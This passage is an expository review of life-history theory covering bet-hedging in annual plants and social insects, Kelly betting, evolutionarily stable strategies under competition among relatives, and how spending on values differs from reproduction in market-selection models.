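If its relatives' seasons were independent, the plant should make only leaves until day 80, when its expected remaining life is ten days, the same as the seed-making period in the fixed season. Half of all plants would die before then without making seed, but the average yield would be about 1,490 grams, nearly twice what a plant gets by switching on day 59.

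Most of the benefit of hedging comes from the early start rather than from the mixture. For the plant that shares its season with its relatives, the best single switch is also on day 59, with a geometric mean yield of 605 grams. The four-part schedule yields 621 grams, a gain of 3%. If that gain is the mixture's only advantage over an early switch, natural selection would favour the mixture only weakly.

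Koshkin and colleagues generalised the model to intermediate correlations and to plants whose growth slows with size. As the correlation between lifetimes increases, plants should start to reproduce earlier, but the mixed period gets shorter. When the correlation is low, the mixed period is long and most production still goes to leaves. At zero, it merges with the period of pure growth, and the switch is abrupt again. According to their results, the example plant starts its final seed-only phase on day 80 if the risks are independent, day 75 if the correlation is a half, and day 72 if it is one.

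They also allow for what happens to the seeds. If seedlings crowd each other, doubling the crop may add few survivors, which makes plants more cautious still. When extra seeds add almost no survivors, the mixed period disappears again and the plant switches early. But if seed-eating animals can eat only so much, a large crop may lose a smaller fraction of its seeds than a small one. Plants then do best to gamble on a long season and switch late and abruptly.

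### Insect colonies that switch too gradually

Oster and Wilson argued in 1978 that random variation always makes it best to switch gradually from producing workers to producing queens and males, and unpredictable seasons became biologists' usual explanation for gradual switching in wasps and bees. In *Adaptive dynamic resource allocation in annual eusocial insects*, Mitesser and colleagues tested this argument with the colony model described earlier. They let the length of the season vary from year to year for all colonies at once and searched for the schedule with the highest geometric mean.

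As variation increased, it was at first best for the colony to keep its abrupt switch but make it earlier. Raising workers and reproductives together became best only above a critical level of variation. This is because the colony already spends the last part of an average season raising only queens and males, so if the season ends a few days early, it still produces some, though fewer. Koshkin and colleagues derived a similar threshold mathematically. For the plant in the example, a mixed period is certain to be best if the uncertain part of the season lasts more than about 34 days.

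To apply the model to the sweat bee *Lasioglossum malachurum*, Mitesser and colleagues needed to know how much its seasons vary. They had direct counts of foraging days for only a few years, so they used German weather records going back to 1947 and the dates on which wild flowers, oaks and grapes reached certain stages. The six measures varied by about 5% to 10% from year to year, which suggests a standard deviation of about five days in a foraging season of 50. With that much variation, the model predicts an abrupt switch if all season lengths within a range are equally likely, and a transition of less than five days if they follow a bell curve. In the five colonies that researchers had watched daily, the transition lasted about 11 days.

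The study covered only five colonies, and weather records measure the bees' season only indirectly. But the observed transition is more than twice as long as the longest prediction, even though the authors used their highest estimate of variation. They think the long transition more likely occurs because the queen can lay only a limited number of eggs a day, because workers become less productive in larger colonies, or because some workers reproduce at the colony's expense. The first two explanations resemble the limits on reproductive growth and the slowing growth discussed for plants.

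When variation was above the threshold, the best schedule often began with a burst of queens and males, then went back to raising workers before the final reproductive phase. The plant in the example has the same burst between days 59 and 63. Koshkin and colleagues regard it as an artefact of a model in which the season suddenly becomes uncertain on a particular day. In Mitesser and colleagues' calculations, the burst nearly vanished when season length followed a bell curve, so that the risk built up smoothly.

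### Three ways to hedge

A lineage can hedge its bets by switching to reproduction early, by changing its allocation more than once within a life, or by producing offspring that follow different schedules. An early switch lowers the variance of each plant's yield (σ²), and varied offspring lower the correlation between relatives (ρ).

Which of them works best depends on how much the possible seasons differ. In the earlier example, two seasons were equally likely and the whole lineage shared the same one. We can compare seasons of 80 or 100 days with seasons of 50 or 100.

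| Form of hedging | Geometric mean yield, 80 or 100 days | Geometric mean yield, 50 or 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every plant switches once, early | 2,044 | 150 |
| Some offspring switch early, others on day 90 | no gain over 2,044 | 340 |
| Every plant makes some seed before the earlier deadline, then grows again if it is still alive | 2,309 | 472 |

If seasons last either 80 or 100 days, a single compromise date does fairly well in both, and there is no reason for offspring to switch to reproduction on different dates. If they last either 50 or 100 days, any compromise is bad. A plant that switches on day 44 or 45 makes only 475 grams in a long season, against 8,103 for a plant that waits until day 90. The lineage does better if about half its seedlings switch on day 40 and the other half on day 90. Germination is the extreme case. A seed cannot half germinate, so the only way to compromise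 is for some seeds to sprout and others to wait.

A plant that can go back to growing leaves does better than either, because surviving to day 51 shows that the season is long. It can then use the 50 days left as if it had started again with a much larger body. But many annual plants cannot easily return to leafy growth after flowering, for the reasons Fox raised about buds.

All of this assumes that the plant has no warning. According to *Ecological, (epi)genetic and physiological aspects of bet-hedging in angiosperms*, plants can adjust to regular variation, such as the seasons, while bet-hedging is for variation they cannot predict.

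### Evidence from deserts and test tubes

Annual plants in the Sonoran Desert provide the longest field test of bet-hedging. Venable followed ten species on Tumamoc Hill in Arizona for 22 years, recording how many seeds germinated and how many offspring the survivors produced. If dormancy is a hedge against bad years, species whose success varies more from year to year should keep more of their seeds in the soil. The Desert Laboratory's *Bet hedging seed banks* reports this pattern. Most of the variation came from rainfall, and the species whose success depended most on rain had the lowest germination fractions.

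The prediction is specific and the record unusually long, but the test compares only ten species, which may also differ in other ways. Cohen's formula shows that the best germination fraction also depends on the chance that a buried seed survives, and *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* points out that it depends on traits that help the seedling later. Gremer and Venable (2013), in *Bet hedging in desert winter annual plants*, likewise tie the value of delayed germination to the conditions that seedlings meet. A species might therefore have low germination because its buried seeds survive well, rather than because its seedlings face more risk.

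In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging*, Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues (2009) grew twelve separate lines of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, alternating between still and shaken tubes for up to 16 rounds. Each round ended when cells appeared whose colonies looked different from those of the cells that had started it. The experimenters started the next round from a single colony of the new kind, so the common type left no descendants, however fast it had grown. In most lines, a new mutation produced the new appearance each time. In two lines, a type evolved that switched at random between cells with and without an outer capsule, so it always had both kinds of colony available. It persisted for seven more rounds until the experiment ended. None of the control lines, which the experimenters always continued with the original colony type, evolved switching.

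Sequencing the genome of one switching type revealed nine mutations. The last was enough to cause switching, but it improved growth only in bacteria that already carried the earlier ones. When Beaumont and colleagues reran a round of the experiment, switching evolved in 3 of 36 cases starting from the immediate ancestor and in none of 138 starting from the original strain.

To check that hedging was what kept the switching type alive, the researchers ran the selection again but ignored the colony variants it produced by switching. New mutants drove it extinct every time. This is good evidence that hedging can evolve from scratch and can persist because it spreads risk. It is weaker evidence of how common hedging is in nature, because the experiment favoured it so strongly. Starting each round from a single colony removed the usual disadvantage of producing badly adapted offspring, since they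 never had to compete with faster-growing rivals.

Both tests concern the choice between being active and dormant, or between two forms of cell. There is less evidence about when to switch from growth to reproduction. Mitesser and colleagues cite a review of solitary insects by Hopper, which found weak or doubtful support for risk-spreading in many traits and concluded that conditions often vary too little from year to year to favour much of it, and the bees they studied themselves fit that conclusion.

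### The link to gambling

In the 1950s John Kelly, an engineer at Bell Labs, asked how much of a gambler's money should go on a favourable bet if the gambler reinvests the winnings each time. If a winning bet pays b units for every unit staked and wins with probability p, the fraction that makes the money grow fastest in the long run is

p − (1 − p)/b.

*Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* describes how close this work is to the biology of fluctuating environments, and for Cohen's seeds the two match exactly. A plant that keeps a seed dormant has V seeds next year on average, and one that germinates it in a good year has Y. Relative to keeping the seed, germination is a bet at odds of b to 1, where b = Y/V − 1. Putting this into Kelly's formula gives (pY − V)/(Y − V), which is Cohen's formula. With Y = 4 and V = 0.9, b is 3.44 and the best stake is again 35%.

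Kelly also calculated what a tip about the result would be worth, and the same calculation applies to seeds. If seeds could predict the coming year, they would all germinate before good years and all stay dormant before bad ones, and their stock would grow by a factor of 1.90 a year instead of 1.08. When good years yield a great many seeds, Law and Xue equate the growth lost without this information with the Shannon entropy of the environment, a measure of how unpredictable the years are. In the example, the logarithms of the two growth factors differ by 0.57, and the entropy is 0.69.

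Partial information about the coming year recovers part of the loss, and Law and Xue found that a seed's age can provide it without any sensing of the weather. In their simulations, bad years come in runs of about five. A seed that has been dormant for several years has probably lived through most of such a run, so its age helps predict the coming year. Lineages in which germination depended on seed age grew faster than those in which a fixed fraction of seeds germinated. The gain levelled off once seeds could track their age for about as many years as a bad run lasts. Age doesn't help if each year is independent of the last.

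Some investors and gamblers have reasons not to follow Kelly. Someone who values every unit of money equally and will make exactly ten bets with the odds in the seed example should stake everything each time. This multiplies the money by an average of about 2,900, against about 37 for Kelly's fraction, even though the chance of ending with anything is 1 in 1,024. The average is high because the payoff in the one winning case is enormous, and someone who values each unit equally has to count it in full. A plant lineage has no such preference, and the types that remain after many shared good and bad years are the ones with high geometric means.

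The same is true of agents that accumulate resources to spend later, if they all face the same gambles and reinvest what they win. After enough rounds, nearly all the resources belong to those that staked about Kelly's fraction, whatever their values and whether or not caution served them. Their attitude to risk would matter much less if each could divide its stock among many places with independent risks and redistribute what was left after every round. It could then stake nearly everything and lose a predictable part each time, like the plants scattered among hollows that dry out on different days.

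## Competition between organisms and the timing of the switch

In the plant models so far, each plant grows as if it were alone. In a dense stand, neighbours take light and nitrogen from one another, so the best date for one plant to stop growing may depend on when the others stop.

Maynard Smith (1982), in *Life history strategies and the size game*, describes most earlier work on life histories as a "game against nature", in which an organism does as well as it can under fixed rates of growth, death and birth. The exception he names is a 1978 analysis by Mirmirani and Oster, in which a plant's growth depends on the size of its neighbours as well as its own. Selection also acts on the neighbours, so the best schedule of growth and reproduction in such a model has to remain the best when the neighbours use it too.

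### Stable strategies and relatedness

Biologists call such a schedule an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy that no rare alternative can invade once nearly everyone uses it. Riechert and Hammerstein (1983), in *Game Theory in the Ecological Context*, give a formal definition that goes back to Maynard Smith and Price. Let E(J, I) be the expected reproductive success of an individual that uses strategy J against an opponent that uses I. Strategy I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, either

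E(I, I) > E(J, I),

or

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

A rare mutant almost always meets residents, so it usually fails by doing worse against them than they do against each other. The line with the equals sign covers a mutant that does equally well. If such a mutant becomes more common by chance, it begins to meet its own kind, and the residents' strategy is stable only if they do better against the mutant than it does against itself.

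The condition for an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) is nearly the same as the Nash equilibrium, which game theorists had already defined for rational players. Selection often leads to the same outcome as rational choice because it removes any schedule that a rare alternative can beat. An ESS need not be good for the population, and some games have several ESSs or none.

It also assumes that opponents meet at random, whereas many plants grow among relatives because most seeds fall close to the parent. Relatedness, ρ, measures how much more likely a neighbour is than an average member of the population to carry the same heritable strategy. (In the previous section, ρ was the correlation between lifetimes.) It is 0 for strangers, ½ for full siblings whose parents are unrelated, and 1 for copies. William Hamilton showed in 1964 that a gene which reduces its bearer's reproduction by c and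 increases a neighbour's by b can spread if ρb is greater than c, because part of the benefit goes to other carriers of the gene.

### From two plants to a patch

Mirmirani and Oster modelled a game between two plants, each of which grows more slowly the larger the other is. Each plant's inclusive fitness counts its neighbour's reproduction in proportion to their relatedness. Mirmirani and Oster used Pontryagin's maximum principle to find the growth and reproduction schedules that are best responses to each other.

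Day and Taylor (2000), in *A Generalization of Pontryagin's Maximum Principle for Dynamic Evolutionary Games among Relatives*, instead started from an explicit genetic model and allowed any number of plants per patch. They found that the 1978 method is not valid in general but happens to give the right answer for this game.

Relatedness is an average, so it doesn't fully describe how the carriers of a gene are grouped. If half the plants in a population carry a gene, the carriers may all grow in the same patches or be spread evenly across every patch. When the gene changes the schedule only slightly, its effects add up and the average is enough. When it changes the schedule a great deal, the grouping can also matter, and the new schedule can itself alter the grouping. Mirmirani and Oster's solution relied only on conditions about small changes, which are the same in both approaches.

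In Day and Taylor's main example, a plant of size y in a patch of average size ȳ produces

b = y − αȳ

per unit of time. The average includes the plant itself, and α, between 0 and 1, is the strength of competition. The plant starts at size 1 and can divide its production between growth and seed as it likes until the deadline, T = 10. If α is zero, this is the annual plant from the earlier sections with time counted in units of ten days, and it should switch from growth to seed at time 9.

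The stable switching time with competition takes only a few steps to find. Suppose that everyone switches at time s, and that a rare gene makes its carriers grow slightly longer, so that each puts one more gram into its body and one less into seed. The carrier's own size rises by one gram. Some of its patch-mates carry the gene too, and together the carriers raise the average size in the patch by ρ grams. The carrier's production therefore rises by 1 − ρα per unit of time, which gives it (1 − ρα)(T − s) extra grams of seed by the deadline. The gene spreads if this is more than the gram of seed the plant gave up, and it disappears if it is less. The stable switch comes when the two are equal:

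t* = T − 1/(1 − ρα).

Because ȳ includes the plant itself, ρ is the plant's relatedness to a randomly chosen member of its patch, counting itself. In a patch of n unrelated plants, ρ is 1/n. It is ½ when two unrelated plants share a patch, since each makes up half of the average that slows it down, and it is near zero only when the patch is large.

Day and Taylor also rule out a gradual transition. A gram of body and a gram of seed would have to stay equally valuable throughout, which would require the plant to put a negative share of its production into growth, and that is impossible. The only stable schedule is therefore a single abrupt switch, as it is for a plant growing alone.

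### What strangers lose

The table gives the switching time and the grams of seed per plant when everyone uses the ESS.

| Strength of competition | Strangers (ρ = 0) | Half-related (ρ = ½) | Copies (ρ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2 | switch at 9, seed 1,072 | switch at 8.89, seed 1,089 | switch at 8.75, seed 1,097 |
| α = 0.5 | switch at 9, seed 45.0 | switch at 8.67, seed 50.8 | switch at 8, seed 54.6 |
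| α = 0.8 | switch at 9, seed 1.2 | switch at 8.33, seed 1.8 | switch at 5, seed 2.7 |

Competition itself causes most of the loss. A plant with no competitors makes 8,103 grams, but with α = 0.5 every plant grows half as fast all season, and they could not make more than 54.6 grams each whatever switching date they shared.

Copies reach that maximum because their interests coincide. Unrelated rivals keep growing for longer than would maximize their combined yield, and so make 18% less seed than copies when α is 0.5 and 55% less when it is 0.8. The ratio of their yield to that of copies is (1 − α)e^α, so the proportional loss depends on the strength of competition, α, and not on the length of the season.

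Unrelated plants could all do better by switching at time 8, but that arrangement would not last. The next table shows how much a single unrelated plant in a large patch produces when α is 0.5, depending on when it and its neighbours switch.

| | Neighbours switch at 8 | Neighbours switch at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Plant switches at 8 | 54.6 | 28.8 |
| Plant switches at 9 | 74.2 | 45.0 |

The plant makes more seed by switching at 9, whatever its neighbours do. This has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two suspects is better off confessing whatever the other does, although both would serve less time if neither confessed than if both did. Day and Taylor therefore describe an early switch as a form of altruism, which selection favours only if enough of the benefit goes to relatives.

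Strangers switch at time 9 at every strength of competition, just as a plant without competitors would. Large neighbours reduce a plant's production by αȳ whatever its own size, so another gram of its body still adds one gram of production per unit of time. Stronger competition therefore makes the strangers' schedule more wasteful without delaying the switch. They grow for too long only in the sense that their timing is not adjusted for the production each plant takes from the others.

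The model assumes that all the plants are alike and that each follows a schedule fixed in advance. Fixing the schedule makes no difference to unrelated plants in this example, because their best date to switch is the same whatever their neighbours do. The model also assumes that plants cannot take each other's leaves. Rivals that can seize each other's stock face a different problem, which a later section covers.

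### Why competition can move the switch in either direction

The strangers' unchanging date depends on the formula for production. For any production function b, Day and Taylor's condition is

t* = T − 1/(b_y + ρb_ȳ),

where b_y is the production that an extra gram of the plant's own body adds and b_ȳ, a negative number, is the effect of an extra gram on the patch average. For strangers only b_y counts, so competition changes their date only if it changes what their own growth is worth.

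| What neighbours do | Production | Strangers' switch, compared with a lone plant | Copies' switch, compared with a lone plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take away an amount that doesn't depend on the plant's size | y − αȳ | same | earlier |
| Lower the output of every gram | y × g(ȳ), with g falling as ȳ rises | earlier | earlier still |
| Slow the growth of smaller plants and speed up that of larger ones | y[p + c(y − ȳ)] | later | same |

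The last row gives the light-competition model from *Phenological evolution in annual plants under light competition*, where p is the basic production rate and c is the advantage of being larger than the neighbours. A plant that keeps growing after its neighbours have stopped rises above them and gets more light per leaf. At the ESS, b_y = p + cy, so unrelated plants switch later when competition is stronger.

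With the paper's standard values (p = 3, c = 0.25 and a season of length 1), a lone plant should flower two-thirds of the way through the season. Competing strangers flower 83.5% of the way through and make 18% less seed than a lone plant. Since they all flower on the same day, the extra growth puts none of them above the others.

Because of this race, adapting to better conditions can lower yields. If the production rate rose from 3 to 3.5, plants that kept their old flowering date would make about 10.7 grams of seed each. As the plants adapt, they flower later, 89% of the way through the season, and the yield falls to about 8.6 grams. Without competition, adaptation always raises yields in this model.

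Light competition also changes the effect of losing tissue. As an earlier section noted, losing leaves and seeds at the same rate does not change the best flowering date for a lone plant. Among competitors, flowering moves earlier, from 83.5% to about 75% of the season if both are lost at a rate of 1 per season. Part of a leaf's value is now the advantage it gives over smaller neighbours, and this advantage shrinks as the plants lose leaves.

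Experiments have not settled which row of the table describes real plants. In *Natural selection on traits and trait plasticity in Arabidopsis thaliana*, a study of a small annual, early-flowering plants did better when competitors were present, whereas flowering time made no significant difference without them. This goes against the light-competition model and fits the middle row, in which crowding makes each gram of leaf less productive. But the researchers also suggest that flowering early may help plants escape seed-eaters, which none of these formulas includes.

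Another experiment, *Reproductive efficiency and shade avoidance plasticity under simulated competition*, gave plants light with the colour balance of shade. Eight of the ten species that flowered did so later than usual, a delay that light competition should favour. But seven of the ten had fewer leaves when they first flowered, so in most species the delay did not mean that the plants had grown larger. Most species also put more into reproduction relative to their size. The experiment is only an indirect test of the models, because it measured how individual plants respond to shade, while the models predict which fixed dates will evolve.

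### How tall a tree should be

Trees show the effect of competition most clearly, because a trunk makes no sugar and is useful mainly for lifting leaves above other leaves. *On strategies of plant behaviour* (Morris, Lundberg and Brown, 2016) begins with a tree that only has to be slightly taller than its neighbours to escape their shade. The neighbours then evolve to be taller in turn. This race ends because taller trunks need more upkeep, and at some height growing and maintaining another metre takes more energy than the extra light provides.

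Suppose a tree makes 100 units of sugar a year, plus 4 units for each metre it stands above the average height of its patch, or minus 4 for each metre below. Maintaining a trunk h metres tall uses h²/10 units a year, so another metre uses about h/5 more. If neighbours are unrelated, trees evolve to be taller until h/5 equals 4, at 20 metres. All the trees are then the same height and get no more light than if they were all short, but each uses 40 units to maintain its trunk and has 60 left. If they were all 5 metres tall, each would have 97.5 left.

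As with the annual plants, relatives do better. When a tree's effect on its relatives counts, an extra metre is worth 4(1 − ρ) units, so trees with a ρ of ½ stop at 10 metres and have 90 units left. But here unrelated trees also respond to the strength of competition. If an extra metre is worth 5 units instead of 4, they grow to 25 metres and have only 37.5 units left. A tree's height matters in this example only relative to its neighbours' height, so stronger competition raises what a tree gains from growing.

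Iwasa, Cohen and León modelled tree height and crown shape as competitive games in 1985, and Falster and Westoby reviewed the use of game theory to explain plant height in 2003. In *Optimal characteristics of individual plants in vegetation stands*, Anten (2005) compared real plants with models that find the traits giving a whole stand the most photosynthesis. Real plants tend to be taller than these models predict, with more leaf area and more horizontal leaves, which shade the plants below. In game-theoretic models, the stand with the most photosynthesis is not stable, because a plant that departs from it can gain at the others' expense. The extra height and leaf area are therefore some evidence that competition makes real vegetation wasteful, although the same mismatch could arise if the optimisation models left out some other use of leaves or stems.

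A similar race can occur between animals. Maynard Smith developed his own size game with red deer in mind. Red deer stags hold harems of up to 15 hinds in late autumn, and a stag's chance of keeping his harem depends on how he compares with other stags. Extra growth may therefore help him without increasing the total number of calves in the population. Maynard Smith left relatedness out of his model.

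### Roots and the tragedy of the commons

Below ground, plants compete for water and nutrients. Riechert and Hammerstein describe a game between two desert shrubs, each of which can spread shallow roots near the surface or grow a deep taproot. A shallow-rooted plant gets an amount S of water if it has the surface water to itself, but only S/2 if its neighbour is also shallow-rooted. A plant with a taproot gets U on average, whatever its neighbour does.

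If S is 100 and U is 50, two shrubs do best when each grows shallow roots with probability one half, which gives them an average of 62.5 units of water. But in this population, shrubs with shallow roots average 75 units and shrubs with taproots get 50, so shallow roots spread. At the ESS, every shrub has shallow roots and gets 50 units, 12.5 fewer than the average in the best mixture.

This example also needs the tie-breaking part of the ESS definition. Among shallow-rooted shrubs, a rare taproot plant gets 50 units, the same as the others. But against a taproot neighbour, a shallow-rooted shrub gets 100 units and another taproot plant only 50, so taproots can't spread.

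Ecologists call such a game a tragedy of the commons when it drives all the competitors to spend too much on gaining access to a shared resource. According to the conference abstract *Plant strategies for competition and evolutionary game theory*, models generally predict that competing plants will grow too much root or stem, which lowers the fitness of all of them.

In 2001 Gersani and colleagues tested the prediction on soybeans. Some plants each had a container of soil to themselves, and others shared twice as much soil with one competitor, so the amount of soil and nutrients per plant was the same. The sharing plants grew more root and made less seed than the plants on their own, as the theory predicts. But each sharing plant could also reach twice as much soil, and plants may grow more root in a larger volume whether or not a competitor is present.

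Laird and Aarssen raised a statistical objection in 2005. Experimenters usually compare group averages, and plants can appear to over-invest on average even when none has changed its behaviour. Competing plants seldom end up the same size, because a small early lead in a shared pot tends to grow. If how a plant divides its resources between roots and seeds changes with its size, a pair of unequal plants can have a different average from a pair of equal ones.

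For example, suppose every plant puts half of its weight into stems and leaves, and larger plants put a larger share of the rest into roots. A 50-gram plant makes 12.5 grams of root and 12.5 of seed. A 70-gram plant makes 24.5 of root and 10.5 of seed, and a 30-gram plant makes 4.5 and 10.5. Two plants in separate pots each reach 50 grams, while two plants in a shared pot reach 70 and 30 grams, for the same total. The plants that share a pot average 14.5 grams of root and 10.5 of seed, which is 16% more root and 16% less seed than the plants in separate pots, even though every plant followed the same rule.

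To distinguish this effect from real over-investment, an experimenter has to compare plants of the same size. If plants with competitors have more root than equally large plants without them, size can't explain the difference. The objection doesn't affect the theory or show that over-investment is absent from any particular experiment, but averages alone are weak evidence of over-investment.

### Plants grown with their relatives

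Plants that grow among siblings may compete less if relatedness favours restraint. But siblings also need the same nutrients at the same time and depth, whereas a mixed group may divide the soil between them. A group of relatives could therefore suffer more from competition than a group of unrelated plants.

In 2007 Dudley and File reported that sea rocket, a plant of sandy beaches, put more of its growth into roots when it shared a pot with strangers than when it shared one with siblings. This suggested that the plants could recognise their relatives and were competing less with them. *Biomass allocation in response to accession recognition in Arabidopsis thaliana* compared plants grown with kin, with strangers or alone. When nutrients were scarce, those grown with kin flowered more often than the others. In Day and Taylor's formula, relatives also switch to reproduction earlier than strangers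 do.

However, the *Arabidopsis* plants that grew with kin also had longer stems, which is normally a way of competing for light. Flowering more often also does not necessarily mean making more seed, which is what restraint should achieve for the group. Laird and Aarssen's point also applies here, because siblings are likely to be more alike in size than strangers, so the group averages can differ even if no plant recognises its neighbours.

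Day and Taylor's model does not include kin recognition. Each plant follows an inherited schedule, and ρ describes how closely related neighbours usually are. A better test would compare two populations of the same species, one whose seeds drop beside the parent and one whose seeds travel far. If the plants compete as in the model and both populations have the same season, the short-dispersal plants should have evolved to switch earlier, and they should do so even when grown alone in a greenhouse.

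But the difference may be smaller than the formula suggests, because the formula gives every seed the same value wherever it lands. If the extra seed from a restrained group falls in the same crowded patch, the seedlings compete mainly with relatives for space, and the group gains less from its restraint.

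## How spending on values differs from having offspring

An annual plant that starts making seed five days too late produces about 18% less seed than one that switches on the best day. If its descendants inherit the delay, and the two lines are otherwise alike, the late line shrinks to about a seventh of the other's size in ten seasons. Selection can favor the best date because seeds inherit their parent's schedule. An agent that gathers resources to spend on its values also has to choose when to start spending, but what it spends them on doesn't inherit that choice, so selection can't improve the date in the same way.

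### The comparison term by term

| In an organism | In an agent that accumulates and then spends | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Capital, land or other productive resources | Closely, except that heirs can take over capital |
| Hazard μ | Chance per year of dying or losing the stock | Closely, but death matters less if heirs want the same things |
| Population growth rate r | Rise in the price of what the agent wants | Often no counterpart |
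| Offspring | Spending | Only as the quantity that the schedule should maximise |

Body size and capital play the same role in the models, and the marginal rule applies to both. But farmland, unlike a body, remains after its owner dies. If heirs want the same things as the founder, a death in the family need not count as a loss, and μ covers only losses from causes such as theft, war and bad investments. In the earlier example with P(w) = w^0.75 − 0.1w, an animal in a stable population with a hazard of 0.05 should stop growing at size 625. A family with the same production function and a hazard of 0.005 should accumulate until its stock reaches about 2,600.

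An organism's discount rate includes the population growth rate, r, because a birth counts as a share of the population, and a later birth is a smaller share of a growing one. A music lover, by contrast, enjoys a concert just as much if the neighbours have grown richer. An animal whose population grows at 0.10 a year should therefore stop growing at size 81 instead of 625, whereas a saver with the same hazard should continue to 625 however fast others grow, unless prices change. If the things the saver wants become 3% more expensive every year, the saver should stop at about 300. Tannira and Bettencourt put population growth in the same category as inflation, since both change how a reward is measured during the wait.

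Offspring and spending are alike only in that a good schedule makes each as large as possible. The rule for the best date therefore works for both, and an agent that wants to spend can take it as advice, but that doesn't mean agents that follow it will be common. Biologists expect trout to mature at about the right size because trout with better timing leave more trout. A saver with better timing gets more of what it values, such as music lessons, but this doesn't create more savers like it. The closest thing a saver has to offspring is whatever starts another accumulation, such as a child with a farm of its own or a new branch of a firm. Spending is more like making seeds that can't sprout. A plant that put a tenth of its seed material into such seeds would leave a tenth fewer descendants, whatever day it made them.

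The model in *The Evolution of Time Preference with Aggregate Uncertainty* (Robson and Samuelson, 2008) drops people after their last birth, because death and a life without further reproduction are "essentially equivalent fates from a biological point of view". In this model, which leaves out any help that the old give their descendants, a mutation that raised fertility even slightly would spread even if it removed every year of life after the last birth. An agent that has switched from accumulating to spending is in the same position as an animal that will never breed again.

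Agents that want to spend still exist, and Robson and Samuelson's account of human tastes suggests why. People like food, shelter and status because these things used to help them reproduce, and they pursue them without working out the consequences for their descendants. When their surroundings differ from those in which the tastes evolved, people can end up buying things that help neither growth nor reproduction. Selection can therefore produce spenders as a by-product, but it does not make them spend at the right time.

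### What early spending costs

Suppose that two lineages start out equal, and that each could grow at a rate g. One reinvests everything. The other spends a share s of its growth, so it grows at (1 − s)g, and after t years its size relative to the first is

e^(−sgt).

If a lineage spends a share s of its growth while an initially equal rival reinvests everything and grows at rate g, the spender falls to half the rival's size after ln 2/(sg) years. At a growth rate of 2% a year, this takes about 350 years for a lineage that spends 10% of its growth and about 3,500 years for one that spends 1%. The spender still grows. After 350 years, the lineage that spends 10% is about 540 times its original size, while its rival is about 1,100 times its original size.

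If growth never ended, the spender's share would shrink towards zero. But growth may end, for example when competitors have claimed every resource within reach. The lasting loss then depends on how many times a stock can double before growth ends, not on how quickly it doubles. If the rival doubles D times, the spender doubles only (1 − s)D times and ends at a fraction 2^(−sD) of the rival's size.

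| Share of growth spent | Final size after 10 doublings | After 50 doublings | After 200 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% of rival's | 97% | 87% |
| 1% | 93% | 71% | 25% |
| 10% | 50% | 3% | 0.0001% |

Fifty doublings multiply a stock by about 10^15 and take roughly 1,730 years at 2% a year. After that much growth, the lineage that spends 1% still has 71% of its rival's size, while the one that spends 10% has only 3%. These figures assume that growth ends for both at the same moment, as it would if they were dividing up one territory. If each had its own territory to fill, the spender would reach the same final size as its rival, but about 18 years later if it spent 1% and about 190 years later if it spent 10%.

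An agent that waits until growth has ended before it spends anything loses nothing in this comparison, and if it values each unit of spending equally, it gets far more of what it wants. Over the fifty doublings, the lineage that spends 1% buys things worth about 0.7% of its rival's final stock, but ends with 29% less stock than its rival. Waiting is also better for a single purchase. A lineage that once spends a tenth of its stock is a tenth smaller than its rival from then on, whichever year it spends. But if it began with one unit, it gets a tenth of a unit by spending in the first year and about 10^14 units by spending in the last.

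Growth conflicts more sharply with an agent's own values if its returns to spending diminish steeply. The earlier agent with a steadily growing stock and an η of 2 best serves its own values by spending 6% of the stock every year, but this leaves it half the size of a non-spender in under twelve years.

Spending also uses up reserves that could absorb losses. Blume and Easley (2007), in *Market Competition and Selection*, describe Dutta and Radner's result that a firm maximising the discounted value of its dividends holds only a limited reserve, so a long enough run of losses will eventually bankrupt it. Suppose a firm has a 60% chance of gaining one unit each year and a 40% chance of losing one, and pays out anything above a reserve of ten units. It is certain to fail eventually, after about 800 years on average. If it began with ten units and never paid a dividend, its chance of ever failing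 would be only 1.7%. If new firms are varied enough, nearly all the old firms in such an economy will be ones that did not maximise the discounted value of their dividends.

### Which savers prevail in a market

Blume and Easley's own models are the closest to the saver's problem, because consumption in them does nothing for growth. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) summarises the first, published in 1992. Traders repeatedly divide their wealth between consumption and bets on what will happen next, and the prices of the bets depend on how much everyone stakes. If one trader's rule for saving and betting gives the highest expected growth in its share of total wealth, that trader eventually owns everything. A trader achieves this by saving at the highest rate in the market and spreading its bets in proportion to the true probabilities, as Kelly's gambler does. Traders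 who rationally pursue their own ends can be driven out, because those ends may call for saving less.

A small difference in saving can create a large gap in wealth. If two traders start with equal wealth and bet equally well, but one saves 98% of its wealth each year and the other 97%, the second will have about half as much as the first after 68 years.

In later versions, each trader plans ahead with its own discount factor β, and its survival depends on a score equal to ln β minus a penalty for inaccurate beliefs. Any trader whose score is below the highest in the market eventually has almost nothing. The penalty is the relative entropy between the true probabilities and the trader's, which measures how far apart they are. A trader who thinks a fair coin lands heads 60% of the time has a penalty of 0.020 per round, about the same as an extra 2% of discounting. A patient trader with inaccurate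 beliefs can therefore outlast an accurate but impatient one.

These results hold only if traders can bet on every possible outcome. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two equally patient traders hold an asset that doubles their money each period, but one believes it will triple it. The optimist saves more because of this mistake, and by the tenth period the trader with correct beliefs has only about 2.5% of their combined wealth. If the two could bet against each other on the return, the optimist would lose everything instead.

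If the economy grows without limit, a trader's score becomes its discount rate plus η times the growth rate, and among traders with accurate beliefs the lowest score wins. In an economy that grows at 2% a year, a trader with a discount rate of 2% and an η of 1 scores 4%. It outlasts a more patient trader with a discount rate of 1% and an η of 2, who scores 5%. Growth therefore favours traders with a low η, for whom extra consumption loses value more slowly as they consume more.

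All of these models rank traders only against the others present. In 1950 the economist Alchian, whom Blume and Easley quote, compared markets to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone dawdles. If every trader spent a tenth of its growth, none would fall behind.

### Patience that parents pass on

Other economists have asked how natural selection would shape parents' attitudes to the future. In their models, consumption usually keeps people alive and fertile, so it is not spending on terminal values. The models predict how patiently parents will invest in themselves and their descendants, but their predictions differ on whether selection leaves people with any impatience.

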